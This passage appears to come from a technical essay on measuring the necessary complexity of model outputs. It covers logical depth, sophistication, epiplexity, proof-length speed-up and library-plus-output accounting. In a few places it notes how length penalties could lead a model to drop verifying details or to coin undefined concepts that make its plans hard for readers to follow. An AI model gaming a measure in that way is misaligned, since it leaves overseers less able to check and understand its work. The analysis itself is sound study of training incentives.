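Krajíček also shows that a formula can have a short proof and still have a large *i*, if there are functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. Let *h* be such a function, with a different value for every input, and let *b* be one of its values. The formula makes a claim about any *x* for which *h*(*x*) = *b*. A short proof gives the one input *a* with *h*(*a*) = *b*, shows that *x* must equal *a*, and checks the claim for *a*. The proof is easy to verify, but a general method for finding such proofs quickly would reveal information about *a* that no fast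 method can extract from *b*.

### Work that the task did not call for

Depth has one clear advantage over length as a measure of necessary complexity, because ordinary padding barely affects it. Copying a licence notice, printing 1,000 random bytes and generating wrappers by a fixed rule are all fast, so adding their output to a program increases its depth by little more than the time needed to write the extra characters. A large depth therefore indicates that an output contains the results of substantial computation.

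A theorem by Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues links depth to what a problem requires. They consider the task of finding values that make a logical formula true, and measure depth in bits with *K*<sup>t</sup>. Suppose one solution has conditional complexity *m* and depth *d*, so that a fast program of *m* + *d* bits prints it. Fast programs of that length must then be able to print around 2ᵐ solutions, because otherwise the solution's position in a list of them would describe it in fewer than *m* bits. A random program of *m* + *d* bits prints one of these solutions with a probability of about 2ᵐ/2ᵐ⁺ᵈ, or 2⁻ᵈ, ignoring polynomial factors. So if a formula has a shallow solution, trying random programs soon finds one. If no fast randomised method can find a solution, every solution must be deep relative to the formula, and that depth is necessary.

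However, a short answer can't be deep at any demanding level of significance, no matter how much work went into finding it. In 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is 193,707,721 times 761,838,257,287, a result that reportedly took him "three years of Sundays". The smaller factor is only 28 bits long, so a program that prints it is about as short as any program that searches for it. The same is true of the word "yes" as an answer to whether the Riemann hypothesis holds. Depth can reflect the work behind an answer only if the answer is too long to write out in a short program.

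A more serious problem is that depth measures the computation needed to produce an output, not the effort needed to check and read it. Suppose the task is to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is the 2,000-bit number *n*. The answer is deep given *n*, but it is easy to read and can be verified with one multiplication. Checkability, the property that a weaker verifier can reliably tell correct outputs from wrong ones, is therefore worth treating separately from difficulty.

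An output can also be shallow and hard to follow. For example, a fast program can write a proof of the pigeonhole principle from the number of holes, *n*, if the proof may introduce abbreviations. Krajíček notes that the *Kt* of such a proof is only of the order of log *n*, although its length grows as a power of *n*. A reader who knows the rule that generates the proof has little left to understand, but one who receives only the finished text has to work out the rule or follow every line, however low the proof's depth or *Kt*.

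Depth reflects the work embodied in an output, but a trainer can't use it to tell whether the task needed that work. Suppose someone takes a hash function, a standard routine that scrambles its input into 256 apparently random bits. They start from zero, apply the function to its own result a trillion times, and record every billionth value in a comment at the end of a correct program. The comment is 256,000 bits long, and a program of perhaps a few thousand bits can generate it. If the function has no shortcut, every program of similar length that generates the comment needs something like a trillion evaluations. The comment is therefore very deep, even though deleting it wouldn't change what the program does.

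One could again subtract a minimum, defining gratuitous depth as an output's depth minus the lowest depth of any output that passes the acceptance test. This would correctly classify the whole comment as surplus, but the trainer would have to know the minimum, and the result would depend on every choice made in designing the test. If an output only has to state correctly whether *n* is composite, "yes" passes and is shallow, so all the depth of an answer that also gives the two factors counts as gratuitous. A penalty on depth would teach a model to leave out the factors, even though they let a reader confirm the answer with one multiplication.

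## Separating structure from randomness in an output

Depth and *K* each give an output a single number. In 1974 Kolmogorov proposed dividing the information in an object into two parts instead. The first part describes the object's regularities, and the second supplies the details that follow no rule. If the first part held what a task requires and the second held everything else, a trainer could penalise the second part.

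The field's terms encourage that hope. In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi gives the example of a series of planetary observations. The first part of its description contains the laws of gravity and the parameters of the observations, and the second contains the measurement errors. He calls the first part meaningful information and the second accidental information. "Accidental" is close to Brooks's term for difficulties that are not inherent in a problem. Vereshchagin and Vitányi go further in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* and label the two parts "valuable" and "useless".

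### Two-part descriptions

The simplest kind of model for a string *y* is a finite set *S* of strings that includes *y*. To describe *y*, first give a program that lists the members of *S*, then give the position of *y* in the list. The first part takes *K*(*S*) bits, the length of the shortest program that prints the whole list. The second takes about log₂|*S*| bits, where |*S*| is the number of members. Since the two parts together determine *y*,

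*K*(*y*) ≤ *K*(*S*) + log₂|*S*| + *c*

for some constant *c*. The *Kolmogorov structure function* gives the smallest possible second part when the first part may take at most α bits:

*h*<sub>y</sub>(α) = min { log₂|*S*| : *y* ∈ *S*, *K*(*S*) ≤ α }

By the inequality above, α + *h*<sub>y</sub>(α) is never more than a constant below *K*(*y*). When the sum reaches *K*(*y*), the two-part description is as short as the best program for *y*. The simplest set that achieves this is the *minimal sufficient statistic*. Vereshchagin and Vitányi treat its complexity as the number of bits of meaningful information in *y*.

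Suppose *y* is the pattern 0101… repeated to a length of one million bits, with 10,000 randomly chosen bits flipped. There are about 2<sup>80,785</sup> ways to choose which bits to flip. The table gives rough sizes for four sets that contain *y*.

| Set | First part (bits) | Second part (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of a million bits | 50 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,050 |
| Strings that differ from 0101… in exactly 10,000 places | 100 | 80,800 | 80,900 |
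| Those of the previous strings that match *y* in the first half | 40,500 | 40,400 | 80,900 |
| *y* alone | 80,900 | 0 | 80,900 |

The structure function starts near a million bits and drops to about 80,800 once α reaches 100. It then falls by one bit for every bit added to α, until it reaches zero. A model with fewer than 100 bits underfits because it misses the pattern, while one with more overfits because the extra bits only record where some of the flips are. The second set in the table is the minimal sufficient statistic, so *y* has about 100 bits of structure and 80,800 bits of noise.

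A set also explains *y* better if *y* is a typical member of it, meaning that picking *y* out takes about log₂|*S*| bits even for someone who already has the set. The noisy string is not typical of all million-bit strings, because its pattern allows it to be picked out with far fewer bits than most of them need. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that, for every limit α and up to logarithmic terms, *y* is as typical a member of the set with the shortest second part as of any set within that limit.

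### Sophistication and effective complexity

Koppel used programs as models instead of sets. His measure, *sophistication*, was originally for infinite sequences. For a finite string *y* and a precision *c*, the usual definition is

soph<sub>c</sub>(*y*) = min { |*p*| : *p* is total, *U*(*p*, *d*) = *y* for some *d*, |*p*| + |*d*| ≤ *K*(*y*) + *c* }

The program *p* is the model, and *d* is the data it uses to produce *y*. For the noisy string, *p* writes 0101… and flips the bits at the positions that *d* encodes. For computer code, *Defining and Generating Compositional Structure* (Elmoznino, Kasetty and colleagues, 2026) compares the model to a library of reusable functions and the data to the code that uses the library.

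A program is *total* if it halts on every input. If *p* did not have to be total, it could be a general-purpose interpreter, and *d* could be the shortest program for *y*. Chedid's *On Natural Representations of Objects* explains that all strings would then appear to have equally little structure, because the interpreter's length is the same for every string.

The physicists Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd proposed a similar measure, *effective complexity*, which uses probability distributions as models. *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth* (Ay, Müller and Szkoła, 2008) makes the definition precise. For a distribution *E*, the paper adds *K*(*E*), the length of the shortest program that computes *E*, to the entropy *H*(*E*), roughly the average number of bits needed to identify a string drawn from *E*. *E* is a good explanation of *y* if this total is close to *K*(*y*)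 and *y* is not much less probable under *E* than a typical string drawn from *E*. The effective complexity of *y* is the smallest *K*(*E*) among its good explanations.

Ay and colleagues proved that an incompressible string of *n* bits has an effective complexity of at most about log₂ *n*, roughly the number of bits needed to state its length. They also proved that for every *n*, some string of *n* bits has an effective complexity close to *n*. Versions of the measure that use sets, programs or distributions agree up to logarithmic terms, as long as the precision can shift by a similar amount.

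### Four kinds of content

A two-part description separates content that follows a pattern from content that doesn't. We can check whether it also separates necessary from gratuitous content by looking at one example of each of the four combinations.

| Content | Does the task need it? | Where it belongs in a two-part description |
|---|---|---|
| A key lemma that a proof uses 50 times | Yes | Model |
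| A table of measured constants in a program that corrects sensor readings | Yes | Data |
| A superfluous class hierarchy whose parts all follow one template | No | Model |
| A comment made of random characters | No | Data |

A penalty on the data part would discourage the random comment and the measured constants equally, even though the program gives wrong readings without the constants. A penalty on the model part would apply to the necessary lemma as well as the unnecessary class hierarchy. Each part of the description contains something the task needs and something it doesn't, so neither penalty removes only what is gratuitous.

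This happens because the definitions refer only to *y* and a programming language, not to a task or an acceptance test. If a customer decides that the sensor program no longer has to correct its readings, the table of constants becomes gratuitous, but the program's sophistication stays the same.

Vitányi's examples show that whether information is "accidental" has little to do with whether a task needs it. He encodes a string that repeats a two-bit pattern 13 times as a machine that repeats the pattern and an input, 13, that sets the number of repetitions. He treats that number as the random part, but if the task is to repeat the pattern 13 times, an output with 12 repetitions fails. In the planetary example, he counts the parameters of the observations as meaningful, whereas Vereshchagin and Vitányi count them as accidental. An astronomer needs them to predict the next observation under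 either classification.

Conditioning both parts on the task *x*, as in *K*(*y*|*x*), doesn't solve the problem. It shortens the description of content that a program can derive from the task, but that doesn't show whether the task requires the content. The sensor program needs its measured constants, which nobody can derive from the request, but it doesn't need the class hierarchy, which a short rule can generate.

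Effective complexity can reflect a purpose brought in from outside, but only after someone has decided what matters. Ay and colleagues let a scientist restrict which distributions may count as explanations. In their example, a scientist thinks it important that the fine-structure constant, a basic number in physics, is about 1/137. This scientist accepts only distributions that make such a value likely, and so tends to find a higher effective complexity than a colleague who regards the value as chance.

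One could go further and use the acceptance test itself as the model, with *S* as the set of all outputs of the same length as *y* that pass the test. The second part of the description then records only choices that the task leaves open. This gives the right answer for three of the four examples. Every passing sensor program needs the constants in some form, while the class hierarchy and the random comment are optional. But if another passing proof of the same length works without the lemma, the lemma counts as an open choice, even though deleting it would break the proof at hand.

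### Problems with sophistication itself

Sophistication also has trouble separating structure from randomness, which is what Koppel intended it to do. In *The problem of Sophistication*, a talk about the whole family of measures, Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans argue that requiring programs to be total doesn't exclude general-purpose interpreters. Their example is an interpreter that runs any program but stops it after a number of steps given by the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no realistic computation would reach the limit.

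The interpreter is total and has a fixed length. Given the shortest program for *y* as data, it prints *y*, unless that program takes an extremely long time to run. If the precision *c* is large enough to allow for the interpreter's length, the sophistication of any ordinary string is therefore at most that length. The whole proof, including the lemma in the table above, moves into the data part.

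Whether *c* is large enough depends on the programming language. Bloem and colleagues show that in some universal languages the interpreter is always the selected model for ordinary strings. In others, every model is too long except those that contain all of *y*, so sophistication equals *K*(*y*) up to a constant. Changing the language changes *K*(*y*) by at most a constant, but can change *y*'s sophistication from almost nothing to nearly *K*(*y*). They suspect that no two-part description can separate structure from incidental detail unambiguously, although they call their arguments for this broader claim informal.

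Sophistication can also be unstable within a single language. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* proves that for some constant *e* and every large *c*, there are infinitely many strings *y* for which

soph<sub>c</sub>(*y*) − soph<sub>c + e log c</sub>(*y*) ≥ ¾ |*y*|

The change in precision doesn't depend on the length of *y*, so for a long enough string, a negligible increase in the permitted description length can reduce the measured structure by three quarters of the string's length. A trainer who wanted to penalise sophistication would have to choose *c*, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one value over another.

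### What highly sophisticated strings contain

To compare sophistication with logical depth, the same paper converts running times into program lengths with the *inverse Busy Beaver function*:

bb(*t*) = min { |*p*| : *p* halts after at least *t* steps }

Let bb(*t*) be the length of the shortest program that runs for at least *t* steps and then halts. The theorem states that soph<sub>c</sub>(*y*) and bb(depth<sub>c</sub>(*y*)) agree up to terms of order log |*y*|, if we allow *c* to shift by a similar amount.

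One half of the proof is as follows. Suppose a total program *p* produces *y* from *d*. Since *p* halts on every input, a program only slightly longer than *p* can run it on all inputs of the same length as *d* and then halt. This takes at least as long as *p* needs to produce *y* from *d*, apart from small overheads. So bb of the depth is at most about |*p*|.

The theorem implies that if a string's sophistication is 100,000 bits and the logarithmic terms are comparatively small, every near-shortest program for it must run longer than any halting program of somewhat less than 100,000 bits. As sophistication increases, these running times grow faster than any computable function, so no computer could print such a string from a near-shortest description. This agrees with the interpreter argument of Bloem and colleagues, who conclude that only information this deep would raise a string's sophistication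 under the languages they describe.

The known examples of such structure involve the halting problem, the question of which programs eventually stop. One example is a table that records whether each of the 2ⁿ − 1 programs shorter than *n* bits halts. Its complexity is only about *n*, because someone who knows how many of the programs halt can run them all until that many have stopped. But the table is full of structure that no fast program can reproduce.

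Models of other strings also contain information about halting. *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* reports that, for any *y*, the first digits of the number of halting programs of length *K*(*y*) are enough to compute a nearly minimal sufficient set. A set obtained this way may not resemble a cleaned-up version of *y*. Some researchers therefore also require a short total program that computes the set from *y*. This stricter rule greatly increases the measured structure of some strings.

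Highly sophisticated strings exist, but no one can prove that a particular long string, such as a program or a mathematical proof, is one of them. Sophistication exceeds *K* by at most a constant, so proving that a string is highly sophisticated would also prove a high lower bound on its *K*. Chaitin's theorem rules out proving such bounds beyond a threshold.

### Epiplexity

In January 2026 Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a version for observers with limited computing time, such as neural networks. They define it for a random variable *X*, which in practice is a whole dataset. For a time limit *T*, they consider programs *P* that represent a probability distribution and can both draw samples from it and compute probabilities within the limit. Let *P*\* be the program that minimises

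|*P*| + E[log₂ 1/*P*(*X*)]

where E is the average over *X*. The *epiplexity* of *X* is the length of the best program, *S*<sub>T</sub>(*X*) = |*P*\*|. The second term for that program, *H*<sub>T</sub>(*X*) = E[log₂ 1/*P*\*(*X*)], is the *time-bounded entropy*, the part that remains unpredictable to this observer.

The time limit changes what counts as random. A pseudorandom generator turns a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can tell apart from coin tosses. Such a string has low *K* because the seed and the generator are enough to print it. Finzi and colleagues proved that for observers limited to polynomial time, the string's entropy is almost as large as its length and its epiplexity is close to a constant. The very deep comment of hash values in the previous section would also look like noise to an observer without time for a trillion evaluations.

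This approach doesn't give a useful score for a single proof or program. Finzi and colleagues report that sophistication becomes trivial for every string if one simply adds a time limit. A trainer could measure the epiplexity of a large collection of outputs, but couldn't use that measurement to determine which of two answers to the same question has more structure.

Nobody can search through all programs that meet the time limit, so Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training neural networks. The cheaper method, *prequential* estimation, records how many bits the network needs to encode each piece of data just before training on it. The estimate is the total excess over what the final network would need:

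|*P*| ≈ Σ<sub>i</sub> [log₂ 1/*P*<sub>i</sub>(*Z*<sub>i</sub>) − log₂ 1/*P*<sub>M</sub>(*Z*<sub>i</sub>)]

Here *Z*<sub>i</sub> is the next piece of data, *P*<sub>i</sub> is the network before it trains on that piece, and *P*<sub>M</sub> is the final network. The estimate is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. If the loss fell steadily from 10 bits to 4 bits per token over a million tokens and then stayed there, the estimate would be 3 million bits. Coin tosses score zero because the loss never falls, and very simple data score low because the loss falls almost immediately.

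The prequential method is not rigorous, since the difference between the two sums isn't guaranteed to be an upper bound on the information in the network. *Requential* estimation instead trains a student network on samples from a teacher network and adds up how far their predictions differ at each step. This yields an actual description of the student with a known running time, but the estimation typically takes 2 to 10 times as long as the prequential method. Prequential estimates are usually several times larger, but the two methods rank similar datasets in much the same order.

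### What the epiplexity experiments found

In one set of experiments, Finzi and colleagues trained language models on 100 million tokens to predict cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells that change according to a fixed local rule. The models predicted the state of a 64-cell row after 48 steps. Rule 15, which produces simple periodic patterns, gave low entropy and low epiplexity. Rule 30, which produces patterns that are very hard to predict, gave high entropy but almost no epiplexity. Rule 54, which mixes predictable moving patterns with disorder, gave moderate entropy and high epiplexity. The three rules are about equally short, so *K* would barely distinguish them.

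They also compared web text, chess games and small images, using networks with up to 160 million parameters and a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations. The text had the highest epiplexity and the images the lowest, although the images contained the most information in total. More than 99 percent of the information in the images was random, such as the exact values of individual pixels. Even for text, epiplexity was a tiny fraction of the total.

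The order of the data can also matter. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on chess games written with either the moves or the final position first. Working out the moves from the final position is harder, and the position-first order gave both higher entropy and higher epiplexity. After further training, the network that had learned from this order matched the other on chess puzzles and was considerably better at judging which side was ahead.

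In another experiment with rule 54, one network had to predict the final state directly. As its computing budget grew, it learned more about moving patterns and their collisions, so epiplexity rose. Beyond a certain budget, a network that worked through the intermediate states did better. The best description became much shorter and epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because this network could apply the simple rule repeatedly. An observer with less computing power may therefore need a more complex model of the same data. Finzi and colleagues expect such drops to be rare for natural data, where more computation usually reveals more structure.

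The mathematical guarantees are much weaker than these results might suggest. If one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, then some *n*-bit random variables have epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log *n*. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that this lower bound is far below the growth they estimate for some natural data.

### Learnable structure and usefulness

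Epiplexity avoids some of sophistication's problems by limiting the observer's computation, but it gives the same answers in the four-case test. Suppose a model writes thousands of programs that all contain the same elaborate, superfluous class hierarchy. A network learning to predict the programs has to learn the hierarchy, so the hierarchy adds to their epiplexity just as a necessary shared algorithm would. Measured constants that differ between programs add to the entropy, as does random filler. Finzi and colleagues say that their measure doesn't depend on whether the structure matters for a particular task. They want training data with high epiplexity because a network may be able to reuse what it learns elsewhere, so a penalty on epiplexity would discourage what they want.

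*Compositional Objectives* (Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian, 2026) shows that learnable structure and usefulness can differ widely. It studies an approximation to epiplexity that scores an image network's internal representations, and proves that two representations can receive the same score even though one allows perfect classification of the images and the other allows only guessing. The score depends on how widely a representation spreads its information, not on whether that information includes what is needed to classify the images.

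They also trained small networks on ImageNet, a standard collection of 1.28 million labelled photographs, without using the labels. Training that rewarded representations a fixed observer could predict reduced the observer's prediction error by 84 percent, compared with 19 percent for training that rewarded spread. Yet a simple classifier identified only 3.3 percent of images correctly from the more predictable representations, compared with 7.0 percent from those trained for spread. Both accuracies are very low, and each is an average of two short training runs, so the comparison is weak evidence about larger networks. The proof is stronger evidence because it shows that even a perfect score on this measure cannot guarantee that a representation contains the information a given task needs.

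## How language, library and reader change the minimum

Wilson's program is the shortest of the three prime tests only if Python's `factorial` function is already loaded. The function is in a separate module, and loading it with `from math import*` adds 17 characters and a line break. That lengthens the program from 19 characters to 37, so trial division becomes the shortest at 28.

An output's *library* is the set of functions, definitions and lemmas it may use without restating them. SymPy, a Python package for algebra, has a function for recognising primes, so anyone who has loaded SymPy can write `isprime(n)`, which is 10 characters long. Someone who still has to load SymPy needs 29 characters, one more than trial division needs. The necessary complexity of a task therefore depends on which library an output may use.

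The invariance theorem limits the effect of such choices on *K* to a constant, but the constant has to cover everything that one language provides and the other lacks, so it can be as large as the library. The theorem applies only to programs in general-purpose languages. For proofs and for programs in restricted languages, the difference in minimum length can exceed any constant.

### Stronger axioms, shorter proofs

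A proof can use axioms without proving them, and stronger axioms can make it enormously shorter. Z<sub>0</sub> is Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Z<sub>1</sub>, second-order arithmetic, adds axioms about sets of whole numbers, Z<sub>2</sub> adds axioms about sets of those sets, and so on. *Gödel's speed-up theorem*, which Kurt Gödel announced in 1936, states that for every computable function *f*, however fast it grows, some theorem of Z<sub>i</sub> has a proof of *k* steps in Z<sub>i+1</sub> but no proof of *f*(*k*) or fewer steps in Z<sub>i</sub>.

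Gödel never published a proof of his claim, which counts steps. Buss (2021), in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, credits Andrzej Mostowski, and later Andrzej Ehrenfeucht and Jan Mycielski, with proving the version that counts symbols instead. Buss (1994), in *On Gödel's theorems on lengths of proofs I*, gave the first publicly known proof of Gödel's own claim.

To see why the speed-up is plausible, consider the statement "Peano arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction with at most *n* symbols", where *n* is 10¹⁰⁰. Second-order arithmetic proves that Peano arithmetic has no contradiction of any length, and the statement follows at once. The only part of this proof that grows with *n* is the number itself, which takes about 100 digits to write. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so this short proof is not available in it. It can still prove the statement for each particular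 *n*, but Pavel Pudlák showed that, for a suitable version of the axioms, the length of the shortest proof grows at least as fast as *n*/log² *n*, which makes the proof far too long to write down when *n* is 10¹⁰⁰.

Harvey Friedman found similar examples about more ordinary mathematical objects. One is a theorem about branching diagrams called rooted trees. If the *k*th tree in a list has at most *k* + 10 points, and the list is long enough, then some tree fits inside a later one. The theorem has a short proof in second-order arithmetic, but the number of symbols in any Peano arithmetic proof is at least the value of a tower of 1,000 twos, each the exponent of the one below.

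If the acceptance test allows only the axioms of Peano arithmetic, all of that length is necessary, but one additional axiom could make nearly all of it gratuitous. The test therefore has to fix the axioms before anyone compares lengths, because a model that could choose its own axioms would get the shortest proof of any theorem by assuming it.

### Restricted languages, longer programs

Programs show a similar effect. In a *total* language, every program is certain to halt. *Blum's size theorem* (1967), as explained in the programming-languages blog post *Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014), applies to any total language for functions on the whole numbers and any blow-up, such as from *n* to 2<sup>2ⁿ</sup>. The total language can express some function whose shortest program there is longer, by at least that blow-up, than its shortest program in a language that permits infinite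 loops.

To see why, suppose we list every program in the total language with at most *F* characters, where *F* is a huge number such as 2<sup>2¹⁰⁰</sup>. Let *g*(*i*) be one more than the *i*th program's result on input *i*, or 0 if *i* is beyond the end of the list. Then *g* differs from the *i*th program on input *i*, so no program on the list computes *g*. The total language can still express *g* as a finite table, but only in a program longer than *F* characters. A general-purpose language needs only an interpreter for the total language, a loop and the expression `2**2**100`.

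The blog post traces the difference to termination. In a total language the code itself has to guarantee that it halts, while in other languages the programmer can prove this separately. For example, one can find the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger until one of them is zero. From 12 and 18 this gives 12 and 6, then 6 and 6, then 6 and 0, so the answer is 6. This must stop because the sum falls at every step. But in Gödel's T, a total language whose only loop counts down by one, the programmer has to add a counter that starts high enough to allow for all the subtractions.

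Chaitin's theorem depends on the same effect. *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem* (2026) points out that the search program in the theorem's proof can be short because its length includes neither its running time nor a guarantee that it will halt. According to *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming*, translating a program between two languages that can express exactly the same functions can also make it longer.

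Blum's theorem guarantees only that a bad case exists, and the blog post acknowledges that such cases may never arise in practice. It also describes a workaround used in the proof assistant NuPRL, which keeps the termination proof beside the code instead of inside it. This makes the code short, but if the acceptance test requires the termination proof, the proof still counts toward the length of the output.

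### What definitions save in Mathlib

The speed-up theorems concern extreme cases. Everyday mathematics saves length mainly through definitions and lemmas. *Compression Is All You Need* (Aksenov, Bodnia and colleagues, 2026) measures how much length these save in Mathlib, Lean's library, using an October 2025 version with about 464,000 elements, most of them definitions, lemmas and theorems.

The *wrapped length* of an element is the number of tokens in it as its author wrote it. To find its *unwrapped length*, replace every reference with the thing it refers to, repeat until only primitive terms remain, and count them. Primitive terms are basic notions from Lean's core, such as "and" and the natural numbers, and each has length 1. If an element *u* refers *w*<sub>i</sub> times to each element *v*<sub>i</sub>, then

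unwrapped(*u*) = Σ<sub>i</sub> *w*<sub>i</sub> × unwrapped(*v*<sub>i</sub>)

An element's *depth* is the length of the longest chain of references from it down to a primitive term. If every definition used the one below it twice, an element at depth 10 would unwrap to 1,024 primitive terms, and one at depth 100 to about 10³⁰.

In Mathlib, the median unwrapped length grows at roughly this rate, about doubling at each level. Yet the median wrapped length stays between about 50 and 120 tokens at depths up to 300, apart from some outliers among the deepest elements. The longest element when unwrapped, a theorem in algebraic geometry, has about 10¹⁰⁴ primitive terms. An abbreviation from topology with only 7 tokens unwraps to 10⁴⁸ terms.

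The figure of 10¹⁰⁴ greatly exaggerates what someone would have to read, because it counts a lemma again every time another element uses it. With names, each lemma needs to appear only once. If the average element has about 100 tokens, the whole of Mathlib comes to less than 50 million tokens. The figure also doesn't prove that a definition-free proof must be that long, since a quite different proof might unwrap to far less. Wrapped length leaves out some of the proof, because authors can use *tactics*, which are commands that make Lean construct part of it. A tactic's name counts as one token no matter how much Lean generates from it.

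To explain these patterns, Aksenov and colleagues model proofs as strings of symbols and definitions as *macros*, single symbols that stand for longer strings. If the order of symbols doesn't matter, a few macros can make strings much shorter. For example, as in place notation, adding symbols for 10 and 100 lets one write 999 with 27 symbols instead of 999 ones. If order does matter, there are 2ʳ strings of length *r* over just two symbols, far too many for a few macros to cover. Aksenov and colleagues proved that, in this case, if the number of macros of each length grows only polynomially with that length, macros shorten the strings that are hardest to compress by at most a constant factor. Mathlib's lengths fit the model in which order doesn't matter much better. They infer that the mathematics people value is a small and unusually compressible part of all valid deductions.

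The model doesn't identify which of Mathlib's definitions provide the compression, and Aksenov and colleagues call this a deep open problem. Their comparison treats every non-primitive element as a macro, although many are only abbreviations or special cases. The data also record how often one element refers to another but not in what order, so the only evidence for a model in which order doesn't matter is how the lengths grow.

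Some theorems may have no short proof with any library. Aksenov and colleagues give the example of proving that a typical large logical formula is false for every assignment of values to its variables. Researchers believe that the shortest proofs of such theorems are exponentially long, whatever definitions they use.

### Counting the library as well as the outputs

If definitions cost nothing, a model can put its whole answer into the library and hand over a single name. A trainer can prevent this by charging for the library too. For a set of tasks with passing outputs *y*₁, …, *y*ₙ, the quantity to minimise is

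|*L*| + |*y*₁| + … + |*y*ₙ|

where |*L*| is the length of the library and each output may use anything in it.

Suppose a lemma is 200 tokens long and calling it by name takes 5. The table compares defining it once with writing it out at every use.

| Uses | Defined once and called | Written out each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 205 tokens | 200 tokens |
| 2 | 210 tokens | 400 tokens |
| 10 | 250 tokens | 2,000 tokens |

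A lemma with a single use makes the total slightly longer, while a second use nearly halves it.

*ReLay* (2026), which describes a system that turns analog chip layouts into code, applies a more detailed version of this rule that also counts two tokens for each program that imports a definition. If two programs each used the 200-token lemma once, the net saving would be 186 tokens, which is 2 × 195 minus 200 for the definition and 4 for the imports. The system accepts a definition only if at least three programs from three independent design groups use it, so that the library records shared practice.

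Some formulas in this field include no penalty for adding a definition. The standard one, as given in *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026), multiplies a definition's size by the number of programs that contain it. A lemma of size 200 used once would score 200, even though naming it saves nothing.

Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, applied library-plus-output accounting to ordinary Python. Their system, Librarian, has a language model propose several ways of rewriting related programs around a shared library. It discards any rewrite that makes a program pass fewer tests and keeps the one with the lowest value of

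−log *p*(*L*) − Σ<sub>i</sub> log *p*(*y*<sub>i</sub>|*L*)

Here *p* is the probability that a small language model assigns to the text, so familiar code counts as short and surprising code as long. Kovačič and colleagues chose this measure over a token count because the shortest programs are often unreadable, as in Perl golf, where people compete to write the shortest Perl program.

On ten collections of solutions to programming contests, Librarian reduced this score by 47 percent and the number of tokens by 34 percent, counting the new library. The programs also passed more of their tests than before. But 38 percent of the library functions were used only once. Such a function usually adds tokens, like the lemma in the table, though naming a step may still help a reader.

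### Learned libraries that models barely reuse

Other systems have built libraries that contributed almost nothing to their outputs. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined the released logs of LEGO-Prover, which writes proofs for Isabelle, a proof checker similar to Lean. LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 were available to the model in its successful final attempts, and exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions.

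They also re-ran TroVE, which writes Python functions to solve mathematics problems, and found three successful reuses of a learned function in 3,201 questions. When they turned off TroVE's library but kept the number of attempts the same, its accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tested.

LEGO-Prover did no better with newer models. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2025) found that with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o3-mini, no lemma appeared verbatim in more than one solution. Each attempt also used roughly 6 to 14 times as much compute as a simpler method without a library, and LEGO-Prover's advantage disappeared when the two methods were given equal compute.

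If the library counts towards the total, nearly all of those 20,000 lemmas are gratuitous. However, these experiments used models that are now far behind the best, and the problems may have offered little to reuse. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues suspect that TroVE's questions were too varied and that Python's standard libraries already covered what the questions had in common. The results are a reason to measure reuse directly, but only weak evidence that today's models can't build useful libraries.

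### Definitions the reader lacks

A library makes an output shorter for readers only if they know what the library contains. Someone who has never seen Wilson's theorem, for example, needs its proof as well as the 19 characters of code.

One can include this cost by measuring complexity relative to a reader *R*. Let *L*<sub>R</sub> be the set of definitions and lemmas that the reader already knows, and let *D*(*y*) be everything in the library that the output *y* relies on, directly or indirectly. Then

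*C*<sub>R</sub>(*y*) = |*y*| + the total length of everything in *D*(*y*) that is not in *L*<sub>R</sub>

Three calls to the 200-token lemma take 15 tokens if the reader already knows the lemma, and 215 if the output has to include it. The simplest passing output can therefore differ between readers, and including the lemma can be necessary for one reader but gratuitous for another.

A penalty on |*y*| alone rewards a strong model for coining its own concepts. Suppose a model has developed 40 concepts, each taking 200 tokens to define, and uses all of them in a plan of 300 tokens. The same plan in ordinary terms would take 2,000 tokens. The penalty favours the short plan, but a reader who knows none of the concepts would have to study 8,300 tokens, including the definitions, to follow it. Gottlob Frege made a related complaint about proofs in 1893. He wrote that their length "ought not to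 be measured by the yard", in a translation that Buss quotes, because a writer can make a proof look short by leaving out steps.

A Lean proof can't leave out definitions, because the kernel needs every one of them to check it. A trainer can add up all the files the proof depends on, apart from an agreed library such as Mathlib. Nothing enforces this for plans and explanations in English, where a model may use a term in a precise sense it learned during training without ever defining it.

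Scoring the text with a smaller language model, as Kovačič and colleagues did with code, would only partly solve this problem. An invented word is improbable at first, so it adds to the score. After a few appearances, the smaller model can predict the word from its context, with or without a definition. The score would therefore reflect the new word but not the missing definition. A more direct remedy is to agree on a vocabulary that the intended readers know and fail any output that uses other terms without defining them. An ordinary length penalty would then count the definitions.

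Familiar concepts can also make an output needlessly hard. In *Flood and Harvest*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) used a short script to generate and verify an equation that expresses only 1 + 1 = 2 but involves the gamma function, the Riemann zeta function, the golden ratio and *e*<sup>*i*π</sup>. For a mathematician who knows all of these concepts, *C*<sub>R</sub> is only a few dozen symbols higher than for the plain equation, which understates the work of recognizing the longer one as 1 + 1 = 2.

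Counting the full length of every new definition discourages concepts that would be useful later. Aksenov and colleagues give the example of filters, which bring many theorems about limits into a single framework. Filters might have seemed to add unnecessary length to the first proof that used them.

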